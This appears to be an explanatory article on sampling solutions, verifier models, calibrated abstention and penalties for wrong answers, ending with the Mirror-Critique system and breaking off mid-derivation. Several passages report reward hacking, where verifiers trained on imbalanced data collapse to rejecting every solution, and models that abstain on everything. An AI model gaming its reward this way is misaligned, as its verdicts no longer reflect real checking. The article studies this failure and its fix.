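# Choosing among sampled solutions or declining to answer: training solvers and verifiers for accuracy and calibrated abstention

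## Sampling solutions, checking them and declining to answer

A language model produces text one piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution. It can therefore write different solutions to the same mathematics problem, some right and some wrong. A common way to get better answers is to have the model attempt a problem many times and choose among the attempts. Researchers call this test-time scaling because the extra computation happens after training, when someone uses the model.

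A system that chooses among sampled solutions or declines to answer has three parts. The solver is the model that writes candidate solutions. The verifier is a second model, or the same model in a second role, that judges whether a candidate is correct without seeing the reference answer. The selection function is the rule that uses the verifier's judgements to return one of the candidates' answers or to abstain, which means returning nothing. A system that abstains when its answer would have been wrong makes fewer errors but leaves some questions unanswered.

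### One question from start to finish

GSM8K is a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected at OpenAI and described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, so Jeff gets 80 dollars. One of their models, with 175 billion parameters, correctly wrote that five times Brad's share is 100, but then put Brad's share at 25 instead of 20 and concluded that Jeff gets 100. A smaller system answered 400.

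Suppose a solver samples N = 8 solutions to this problem and a verifier gives each one a verification score between 0 and 1. The answers in the table are real, but the counts and scores are hypothetical.

| Final answer | Solutions | Verification scores | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 80 | 3 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

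The simplest selection function is majority voting, which ignores the scores and returns the most frequent answer. Here it returns 100, although the correct answer is 80. A rule that uses the verifier's scores can select the correct answer instead. Choosing the candidate with the highest score gives 80, with a score of 0.9. Weighting each solution's vote by its score also gives 80, by 2.4 to 0.8. Verification can help because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In this problem, 100 fails a simple check, since Brad would have nothing if Jeff had the whole 100 dollars.

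Finally, the system compares the winning answer's mean score, 0.8, with a threshold τ. It returns 80 if τ = 0.5 but abstains if τ = 0.9, even though 80 is correct.

### Why voting works, and what no selection rule can do

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting over sampled solutions, which raised the accuracy of large models such as GPT-3 and PaLM-540B by 12 to 18 percentage points on test sets like GSM8K. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual intuition that many lines of reasoning lead to the one correct answer, while mistakes lead to many different wrong ones.

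Sometimes the solver's mistakes concentrate on one wrong answer. If the solver gives that answer with probability p_w and the correct answer with a smaller probability p_c, more samples make the vote worse, because the vote converges on the answer the solver gives most often. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that the vote picks the correct answer with probability at most exp(−N(√p_w − √p_c)²), where N is the number of samples. If the proportions in the table are the true probabilities, p_w = 0.5 and p_c = 0.375, and the bound is about 41% at 100 samples and about one in 8,000 at 1,000 samples.

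Weighting votes by score helps, but a wrong answer can still win if it appears often enough. Twenty copies of a wrong answer scored 0.2 each total 4, while three copies of the right answer scored 0.8 each total only 2.4. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, weighted voting has a constant shortfall no matter how many samples are drawn, even when the scores are accurate.

A rule that selects among sampled solutions cannot choose a correct answer that none of them contains. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed pass@N, the share of questions for which at least one of N sampled solutions is correct. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, compared majority voting with this limit on 150 recent competition questions, using three open reasoning models and 16 samples each. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared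 among the samples in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). In the other 57% of failures, even a perfect verifier could only have rejected all the samples, so the best option was to decline to answer.

Real verifiers are far from perfect, so overruling the vote can lower accuracy. Ma and Zhang call a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression; the gain in accuracy is rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of questions. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of this kind on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition. A small solver with 1.7 billion parameters scored 35.7% with one sample and 45.9% with a vote over eight. Picking the candidate scored highest by a 72-billion-parameter reward model (a network trained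 to give a text a single quality score) gave only 40.4%, although pass@8 was 61.4%. Reward models did beat the vote on AIME questions when the same solver worked without extended reasoning and its samples were much weaker, so whether a given scorer helps depends on the solutions it scores.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a model that reads all eight attempts and writes its own solution, and this model reached 50.0%. Such a model can produce an answer that none of the candidates contains, so its accuracy can exceed pass@N.

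### Two reasons to return nothing

When none of the samples contains the correct answer, the solver can't answer the question with that number of samples, so the best available outcome is to abstain. A stronger solver might answer it easily.

A word problem that omits a quantity or can be read in two ways may have no single right answer. Cobbe and colleagues had contractors re-solve each other's problems, then repaired or discarded any on which the contractors disagreed. In a further check on a smaller subset, the contractors still disagreed on 1.7% of problems, which the team took as its estimate of the share with serious errors or ambiguities.

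The distinction matters because verification scores are poor at detecting defective questions. Eight solutions may all make the same unstated assumption about an ambiguous sentence, and a verifier that makes it too will score all eight highly. Unless a system specifically checks for defective questions, its abstentions indicate only that its estimated chance of being right was low.

### How solvers and verifiers learn

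Cobbe and colleagues introduced the basic recipe for a verifier in 2021. They trained a solver briefly on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to every training problem, and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a separate model, the verifier, to predict those labels. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one with the highest verifier score. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter solver with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, so adding the verifier improved accuracy roughly as much as making the model thirty times larger.

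Two weaknesses were visible from the start. Accuracy rose with the number of samples up to 400 and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to solutions that happen to fool the verifier, which are more likely to turn up as more solutions are sampled. The training labels were also imperfect, since a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) examined this problem with Llama-2 7B on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. GPT-4 judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of the solutions with a correct answer. This is an extreme case because guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right, while a wrong argument is much less likely to produce the correct integer in a competition problem.

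*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) improves a solver and a verifier over several rounds. Earlier methods trained a solver on its own correct solutions and discarded the incorrect ones, but V-STaR keeps both. In each round, the solver generates 16 solutions per problem. The correct ones are used to train the next solver, and all of them go into the verifier's data. The verifier is trained on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution to prefer the correct one. After three rounds, the Llama-2 systems scored 6 to 17 percentage points higher in mathematics than earlier self-improvement and verification methods.

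More recent systems mostly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards those that earned more. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the case where a simple checking function supplies the reward, for example a fixed amount if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. This function works only on questions that have a reference answer, whereas a verifier must judge solutions without one. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of solutions to one question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With three correct solutions out of eight and rewards of 1 and 0, each correct solution gets about +1.3 and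 each wrong one about −0.8, and the update makes text like the correct solutions more probable and text like the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question adds nothing to the update. Comparison within the group replaces the critic, a second network of similar size that older algorithms use to estimate the expected reward, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. DeepSeekMath still took its rewards from a trained reward model, while the later DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), used only fixed rules.

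In the DeepSeekMath experiments, reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of majority voting but left the ceiling, pass@N, unchanged. Training made correct answers more frequent among the samples without enabling the model to solve new questions. This result comes from one small model in 2024 and may not hold for other models.

### A score for choosing and a score for refusing

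Choosing an answer and deciding whether to abstain require different things from the verifier. To choose among eight candidates, the selection function only needs the correct ones to score higher than the wrong ones. If every score in the table were halved, 80 would still rank first, but its mean score would drop from 0.8 to 0.4, and a system with τ = 0.5 would now abstain.

Declining to answer requires calibration, which means that a score matches the observed frequency of being correct. Among all candidates with a score of 0.8, for example, about 80% should be right. A score can rank candidates well without being calibrated. In V-STaR, the score is the probability that the trained verifier assigns to the entire text of a solution. This probability is a product of many numbers below one, so it is usually tiny and tends to shrink as the text gets longer. It is a good basis for comparing candidates,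 but it is not the chance that a solution is correct. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues does output a number meant as a probability of correctness, but they used it for ranking, which does not show that it is calibrated.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, note that a confidence score need only rank answers coherently if the threshold can be set on labelled examples. One tries different thresholds, counts the errors above each, and keeps the one that gives the desired error rate. The ranking must hold across questions, so that an answer with a high score on one question is more likely to be right than an answer with a low score on another. Ranking candidates correctly within each question does not guarantee this. For example, if a verifier rescales its scores so that the best candidate for every question gets exactly 1, it still chooses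 among candidates as well as before, but no threshold on those top scores can separate the questions it should answer from those it should decline.

Without labelled examples, the threshold has to come from a penalty λ, chosen by judging how bad a wrong answer is. The score must then be a calibrated probability, because errors in the estimated probabilities make the threshold suboptimal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) made this point about pattern recognition.

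### Coverage and selective risk

For a system that may abstain, coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the score threshold for answering lowers coverage and, if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be correct, lowers selective risk as well. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

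*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) reports such a curve for an ordinary image classifier, using the network's highest output value as its confidence. The classifier was tested on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten kinds of object and 10,000 test images. The error falls steeply from 6.79% at full coverage to 2.89% at 90% coverage and 1.05% at 80%. The curve then flattens, because few errors remain, and reaches 0.42% at 70%.

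The classifier makes about 679 errors if it answers all 10,000 images and about 84 if it answers 8,000. Refusing the other 2,000 therefore removes about 595 errors but also discards about 1,400 correct answers. With a worthless score, the error rate would stay at 6.79% at any coverage, since refusing at random removes right and wrong answers in proportion. With a perfect score, the classifier would refuse only the 679 errors, and the error rate would reach zero at about 93% coverage.

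A user still has to pick a point on the curve. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the two standard ways to do this. The user can set a maximum selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk.

### The reject option

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is much older than language models. In studying systems that read printed characters, Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and defined the best system as the one with the lowest expected cost. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* traces the standard cost-based model to Chow's 1970 paper. These costs are hard to set. For example, it is unclear how heavily to penalize an autopilot for handing control back to the driver. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied the trade-off between risk and coverage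 directly, without explicit costs, as *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) recounts.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this approach to deep networks in 2017. They took a trained classifier and searched for a threshold that would keep its error below a chosen level with high probability. On ImageNet, a large image benchmark, the classifier answered almost 60% of cases. They could guarantee with 99.9% confidence that the right label was missing from its top five guesses in at most 2% of those answered cases.

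Two years later, in SelectiveNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv trained the predictor and the reject rule together. They argued that a student who may choose five exam questions out of ten does better to study the five easiest topics than all ten. The network has one output for the prediction and another for the decision to answer, and its training minimises the error on the answered examples while penalising coverage below a target. At 80% coverage, this cut the error from 1.05% to 0.86%. Because the network could settle on the wrong easy examples before learning anything useful, they added a third output, used only in training, that has to predict every example.

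A solver must generate a correct answer before one can be selected, whereas an image classifier with ten labels always has the right label among its options. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines answer selection with abstention. Its verifier's scores weight the vote among sampled solutions, and the system answers or abstains based on the winning answer's average score.

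## The objective, and when accuracy and abstention compete

The solver S turns a question q into candidate solutions s₁, …, s_N, the verifier V scores them, and the selection function returns either one candidate's answer or ⊥, meaning abstention. Yang and colleagues use this setup and seek a verifier that lets the whole system maximise accuracy while also improving honesty through "calibrated abstention".

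The formulation does not define a trade-off between those two goals. A system that declines one more doubtful question reduces both its chance of a correct answer and its chance of an error, so whether declining is an improvement depends on how bad an error is.

### Accuracy alone never rewards abstaining

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so an abstention and a wrong answer both count as 0. If the best available answer to a question is correct with probability p, returning it adds p to the expected number of correct answers, while abstaining adds nothing. Answering therefore gives higher expected accuracy than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

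*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a grader awards only 1 or 0, and gives 0 to "I don't know", then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The proof is trivial, and the paper's broader argument depends on how common such graders are. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade each answer from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains invented facts. So if two models differ only in that one admits uncertainty and the other guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on most leaderboards. The paper concludes that this is why hallucinations (plausible falsehoods, stated with confidence) survive the training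 meant to remove them.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One model, o4-mini, answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. The other, GPT-5-mini, abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower. Ranking models by accuracy can therefore put the less reliable one first. The comparison doesn't show that any laboratory kept a guessing model because of its higher accuracy, so the causal part of the argument is plausible but unmeasured.

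Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards creates the same incentive when it rewards only answers that match the reference. A solver that writes "I don't know" then gets the same reward as one that answers incorrectly.

An objective that gives abstention any value needs either a price for errors or a cap on them.

### The price of an error fixes the threshold

Let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0. For each answer a among the candidates, let p_a be the probability that a is correct, given everything the system has seen. The expected score of returning a is

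p_a − λ(1 − p_a) = (1 + λ)p_a − λ.

This grows with p_a whatever λ is, so the best answer to return is always the one most likely to be correct. Call its probability p. Returning it scores at least as well as abstaining if (1 + λ)p − λ ≥ 0, which means

p ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the threshold τ. A penalty of 1 gives τ = 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. With a penalty of 0, the objective is plain accuracy and the threshold is 0. In terms of odds, the rule is to answer when p/(1 − p) is at least λ. Someone who thinks an error is three times as bad as a correct answer is good should require odds of at least three to one.

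Other scoring schemes lead to the same rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the scale above divided by 1 + λ. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues instead pay t for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that answering pays when p exceeds t. *I-CALM* (2026) tells models that they will get +1, +0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. Answering then pays if 2p − 1 is above 0.4, so the threshold is 0.7. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues prints a penalty of 2 beside the threshold 0.75. Their own formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3, and their 2026 paper uses 3.)

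Over a set of questions with coverage c and selective risk r, the average score is c(1 − (1 + λ)r), which is positive only if r is below 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 3, a system that gets more than a quarter of its answers wrong would score higher by abstaining on every question.

The probability p depends on how likely the solver's answer was to be correct before verification, as well as on the verifier's output. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) works out how much a yes-or-no verdict should change it. Let p₀ be the probability before verification. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability β and a wrong one with probability α, its false-acceptance rate. By Bayes' rule, acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by β/α. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, the factor is 3. An answer with p₀ = 0.6 has odds of 1.5, which become 4.5, or a probability of about 0.82. An answer with p₀ = 0.1 rises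 only to 0.25. At τ = 0.75, the system should return the first and refuse the second, although the verifier accepted both. The formula assumes that, given whether the answer is correct, the verifier's mistakes are independent of the solver's.

### Choosing and refusing separate

The penalty matters only after the system has chosen the best answer, when it compares p with the threshold. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) builds this separation into its definitions by treating the system as a pair of functions, one that predicts an answer and one that decides whether to release it.

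With a fixed solver and calibrated scores, a designer can first make answer selection as accurate as possible and set the abstention threshold later, because changing the penalty never changes which answer the system would give. Accuracy and abstention compete only in the choice of threshold.

This requires using the same p to choose an answer and to decide whether to abstain. A system that chooses by summed scores but abstains by the mean score can abstain even when another sampled answer would have passed the threshold. In the earlier example of twenty wrong copies outvoting three right ones, the winning answer has a mean score of only 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 makes the system abstain, although the right answer has a mean of 0.8.

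In this example, a system has selected an answer to each of 100 questions. Each selected answer is correct with probability 0.9 on the 50 easy questions, 0.6 on the 30 medium ones, and 0.1 on the 20 hard ones. The table gives the expected results of three policies.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Selective risk | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 65 | 35 | 0 | 35% | 30 | −40 |
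| Threshold 0.5 | 63 | 17 | 20 | 21% | 46 | 12 |
| Threshold 0.75 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 10% | 40 | 30 |

Answering everything has the highest accuracy and the worst score at both penalties. The threshold of 0.5 wins at λ = 1 and the threshold of 0.75 wins at λ = 3, as the formula predicts. (Divided by 100, the λ = 1 column is the honesty score that Yang and colleagues report in their experiments.)

Refusing the 20 hard questions gives up 2 correct answers to avoid 18 errors, which is worthwhile at any penalty above 1/9. Refusing the 30 middling questions as well gives up 18 correct answers to avoid 12 errors, which is worthwhile only at a penalty above 1.5. A cautious user and a relaxed one will mostly disagree about the middling questions, since hardly anyone should want the system's answers to the hard ones.

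A cap on selective risk, unlike a penalty for each wrong answer, can make the decision to answer one question depend on the others. Suppose the cap is 20%. The system can then answer the 50 easy questions and 25 of the middling ones, for an expected 15 errors in 75 answers, because the easy questions lower the average risk. On a test without easy questions, the same cap would rule out every middling question, since each carries a 40% risk.

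### What a miscalibrated verifier costs

If the verifier instead rates the 20 hard questions at 0.6, although only a tenth of their answers are right, a system with a threshold of 0.5 answers everything. Its score at λ = 1 drops from 46 to 30, the same as it would get without a verifier. With a threshold of 0.75, nothing changes, because the system refuses a question rated 0.6 whether or not that rating is accurate.

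An error in a score therefore does harm only when it moves a question across the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) shows that a decision on the wrong side of the threshold loses (1 + λ) times the distance between the confidence and the threshold. With the true probability as the confidence, each hard question here loses 2 × |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.8 points, and twenty of them account for the missing 16. Mistakes about questions close to the threshold therefore lose few points.

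Someone with labelled answers could find that only 20 of the 50 questions scored 0.6 have a correct answer, and replace that score with 0.4. The scores would be calibrated again, all 50 questions would be refused at the threshold of 0.5, and the score at λ = 1 would be 40. This recovers 10 of the 16 lost points. The other 6 stay lost because the verifier gives middling and hard questions the same score, and no remapping of scores can distinguish them.

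Calibration isn't sufficient either. On this test, where 65 of 100 answers are right, a verifier that gave every question 0.65 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which questions to refuse.

### When a higher threshold is sure to lower the risk

A stricter threshold makes the remaining answers more reliable only if answers with higher scores are more likely to be correct. Suppose the verifier gave answers to the hard questions a score of 0.95 and scored the rest accurately. A threshold of 0.92 would leave only the hard questions, and selective risk would rise to 90%.

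Abdaljalil and colleagues state a condition, which they call rank-calibration, under which raising the threshold never increases selective risk. For any two thresholds t₁ < t₂, answers scoring at least t₁ but below t₂ must be wrong at least as often, on average, as answers scoring t₂ or more, whenever both groups contain answers.

The proof divides the answers that pass the lower threshold into two groups, those that also pass the higher one and those in the band between. The risk at the lower threshold is the weighted average of the two groups' risks. If the band is at least as risky as the group above it, raising the threshold therefore cannot increase the risk. In the calibrated example, the 80 answers above 0.5 consist of 50 with a 10% risk and 30 with a 40% risk, for an average of 21.25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 keeps only the first 50 and lowers the risk to 10%.

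Rank-calibration is a weaker condition than calibration. Halving every score preserves it, and the verifier that rates the hard questions at 0.6 satisfies it. Rank-calibration also provides only a modest guarantee. At λ = 1, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the risk in the table but also lowers the score from 46 to 40.

The same weighted average shows that the condition is necessary. If some band is less risky than the answers above it, raising the threshold past that band must increase selective risk. Rank-calibration therefore nearly restates the conclusion, and only measurement can show whether a given score satisfies it.

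Abdaljalil and colleagues' measurements show risk falling with coverage on only one of their two benchmarks, although their summary says that risk falls when coverage falls. Their system splits a scientific claim or question into conditions and has a separate model check each one against the evidence. They tested it with six language models, including GPT-5.2. On SciFact, which asks whether evidence supports a claim, refusing the least confident fifth lowered the error rate by 9 to 11 percentage points. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, the error rate was 0.6 to 4.5 points higher at 80% coverage than at full coverage for all six models. Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that refusing the least confident fifth helped on PubMedQA.

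### Where the separation fails

Scores from real models often overstate the chance that an answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the SimpleQA questions, with the scoring rule written into the prompt. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question. A negative score at λ = 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a scoring rule of this kind provides an incentive but cannot ensure that a model accurately estimates its own chance of being correct.

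A model can also report a usable confidence and then make decisions that don't follow from it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found this when it raised the penalty for wrong answers. The models' reported confidence correctly stayed flat, since the penalty does not change the chance of being right, but their decisions did not follow from that confidence. On two sets of very hard questions, their scores fell well below zero at high penalties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items when the stated threshold was only 10%. It also describes an experiment in which frontier models decided better when they answered, estimated their confidence and worked out the expected value in separate steps. Both results favour applying the threshold in code rather than leaving it to the model.

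The separation also assumes a fixed solver, and training under a penalty can change the solver. Suppose a second solver is right with probability 0.94 on the 50 easy questions, 0.5 on the middling ones and 0.1 on the hard ones. It gets 64 of the 100 right, against 65 for the first solver. With the best threshold, it also scores lower at λ = 1, with 44 against 46. At λ = 3 it scores higher, with 38 against 30, because the system now answers only the easy questions and the second solver makes fewer mistakes on them. It is like Geifman and El-Yaniv's student, who studies the easiest topics because the exam allows a choice. The better solver to train therefore depends on the penalty, even though the rule for using either one does not.

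*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found such specialisation in models trained on logic puzzles with different penalties. Each model did best near the penalty it was trained with, and none did best at every penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that these specialists also beat an external threshold when the penalty was high, which is direct evidence against assuming that the threshold can always be added after training.

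If one model plays both roles, the verifier's mistakes are unlikely to be independent of the solver's. A model that misread a sentence while solving may misread it again while checking. In Aksu's formula, this raises α, the chance that the verifier accepts the solver's wrong answers. If α rises from 0.3 to 0.8 while β stays at 0.9, an answer with a 0.6 probability of being correct before the check has a probability of only 0.63 after the verifier accepts it. A system still using the old α would compute 0.82 and return the answer at a threshold of 0.75. Because the two roles share weights, an update that improves the solutions also changes the verifier's scores, and a threshold set before the update may no longer fit.

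Training a single model to answer or abstain can also keep it from improving on questions it often gets wrong. If it is right 40% of the time on a question, answering earns −1.4 on average at λ = 3 and abstaining earns 0, so the reward favours abstaining. Once the model stops answering, it no longer gets the training that might have raised the 40%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a 2026 result in which reinforcement learning with abstention as an action led the model to abstain on everything.

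The derivation also used the same penalty λ for every wrong answer. That is reasonable for competition problems, but elsewhere some errors are worse than others. Abdaljalil and colleagues treat endorsing a false scientific claim as worse than rejecting a true one. If it is three times as bad and the system cannot abstain, the system should endorse a claim only when the probability that it is true exceeds 75%. A claim with a 60% chance of being true would then be labelled "refuted", even though that is the less probable answer. Unequal penalties therefore affect which answer to choose as well as the threshold for abstaining, so the two decisions can no longer be made separately.

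### Whose penalty?

Subtracting points for errors discourages the guessing that right-or-wrong grading rewards, but a fixed penalty applies the same attitude to risk to all users. In the 100-question example, a system built for λ = 1 scores 12 instead of 30 for a user whose real penalty is 3. A system built for λ = 3 scores 40 instead of 46 for a user whose real penalty is 1, and it withholds 18 correct answers that this user would have risked errors to get.

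Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the group of users, and that no single model will be best in general if the threshold is not stated. In 2026 they added that expanding an acronym incorrectly does less harm than misstating an elevator's capacity limit. They also called the common score of +1 and −1 "not uniformly appropriate", although arguably better than plain accuracy.

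*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) grades commercial question-answering products with a penalty of 4 for wrong answers, so a product should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 0.8. The providers are not told this rule in advance, so the test measures how the products behave as sold. But a product tuned for users who would accept a 70% chance of a correct answer loses points for meeting their needs. This mismatch is harder to undo when the penalty is part of training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) observes that each fixed penalty λ gives a model one operating point, so a user who weighs errors differently generally needs a retrained model or a different one.

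Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, as some national exams do. They call this an open rubric. The size of the penalty can then be somewhat arbitrary, because the test measures whether a model adjusts to it. GPT-5-mini scored below o4-mini on plain accuracy but above it once the instructions made clear when to guess.

The researchers also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, a small solver-verifier system with two candidates. A model answers twice, then judges whether its answers agree. It returns the first if they do and abstains otherwise. Without a stated rubric, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy on all four frontier models, so a developer judging it by accuracy would reject it. With the rubric in the prompt, it beat the unaided model at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty,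 they replaced abstention with a prompt to pick the better answer, so the gain there comes from choosing between the two answers.

Open rubrics work better for tests than for ordinary use, where few people attach a penalty to their questions. A system with a separate verifier can instead keep the estimated probability that an answer is correct and let each user or application set its own threshold, so the solver does not have to be retrained when the stakes change. However, the solver then lacks any specialisation that training with a penalty would have produced, and the threshold matches the actual chance of a correct answer only if the probabilities are calibrated on the questions that user asks.

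## How Mirror-Critique votes and refuses

Yang and colleagues published their system, Mirror-Critique, in September 2025. It trains a solver for accuracy alone, then trains a separate verifier on that solver's solutions, and uses a threshold at the end to decide when to abstain. The system responds to a weakness in reward models, which often fail to recognise the correct answer when it is in the minority among the samples. Selecting by their scores therefore gains little over majority voting. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training on right-or-wrong labels alone, which don't show where a solution went wrong, so they try to supply that explanation to the verifier.

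All their numbers come from small models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5-Math series, which Alibaba released in 2024.

### From recorded solutions to a verifier

Mirror-Critique first trains the solver with GRPO, sampling eight solutions per question and giving each a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Solutions that contain computer code count as wrong. This variant of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so if three of the eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375.

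Yang and colleagues keep the solver's solutions and have another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write critiques of them. This critic receives the question, the candidate solution and the reference solution. It goes through the candidate step by step and ends with a verdict of True or False on whether the final answer is correct. The correct verdict is already known, so a filter can discard every critique with the wrong one. The training sets contain 170,000 examples for the 1.5B verifier and 116,000 for the 7B one.

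One critique concerns a problem about a championship with 16 teams. The problem is to find the fewest games that must be played so that any three teams include two that have met. The candidate answered 65. The critique correctly calculates 56, because at most 64 of the 120 possible pairings can stay unplayed without leaving three teams with no games between them. However, at one point it mistakenly states the condition for the graph of unplayed games instead of the graph of played games.

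The filter cannot catch such a slip because the verdict is right. It is generally weak because a critic that has the reference can reach the right verdict by comparing two final answers, even if its analysis is poor. Yang and colleagues checked 30 critiques from each training set by hand and judged 80% and 77% of them accurate. With a sample of 30, a result of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

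The base model could not serve as a verifier because, when asked for a critique, it often repeated its instructions or copied the candidate solution. Yang and colleagues therefore first fine-tune it on the filtered critiques, a supervised step called the "cold start". They remove the reference solution from the prompt so that the model learns to write a critique without seeing the answer. They then train it with reinforcement learning. The verifier writes 16 critiques of each solution and receives a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one, regardless of the quality of the explanation.

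### Why the verifier learned to reject everything

In one experiment, about 75% of the solutions in the verifier's training data were wrong, and reinforcement learning quickly pushed the verifier towards outputting False for every solution. Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking, although the verifier exploited only the imbalance in the data.

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. On this data it earns 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.725 per critique, while a verifier that always outputs False earns 0.75. Judging each solution earns more than rejecting them all only if the verifier accepts correct solutions at more than three times the rate it accepts wrong ones.

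GRPO moves a weak verifier in the same direction. Let v be the probability that a critique of a given solution ends in True. If the solution is correct, the expected update raises the tendency to output True by an amount proportional to v(1 − v). If the solution is wrong, the update lowers it by the same amount. A verifier that can barely tell correct solutions from wrong ones has nearly the same v for both, so with three wrong solutions for every correct one, the net update is towards False. Once v reaches 0, all 16 critiques of a solution earn the same reward, so GRPO can't move the verifier back.

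Other teams saw the same collapse. *RL Tango* (2025) trained a verifier with GRPO, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and found that it soon rejected everything because the solver was mostly wrong early in training. To correct this, *RL Tango* scaled the updates for correct and wrong solutions by one over the square root of their numbers. This only partly corrects the imbalance: at 3:1, wrong solutions still carry about 1.7 times the total weight of correct ones. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) saw a verifier based on Llama-3.2-3B reject nearly all solutions, and the system's accuracy fell from around 45% to almost nothing. Their own method used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and stayed stable, but it also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the balance may not fully explain the stability. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which covers checking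 scientific answers, balances the classes from the start for the same reason.

Yang and colleagues fixed this by sampling equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. A verifier that rejects everything then earns only 0.5, while the verifier in the example above earns 0.75. With balanced data, the verifier's reward and its accuracy on the training data rose fairly steadily.

### What balancing does to the score

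The verification score w is the share of a solution's critiques that end in True. This score is harder to interpret as a probability because the verifier was trained on balanced data, in which half of the solutions are correct.

Suppose w were perfectly calibrated on the balanced data. To get the probability p for a solver whose solutions are correct with frequency π, one would have to restore the true odds:

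p/(1 − p) = w/(1 − w) × π/(1 − π).

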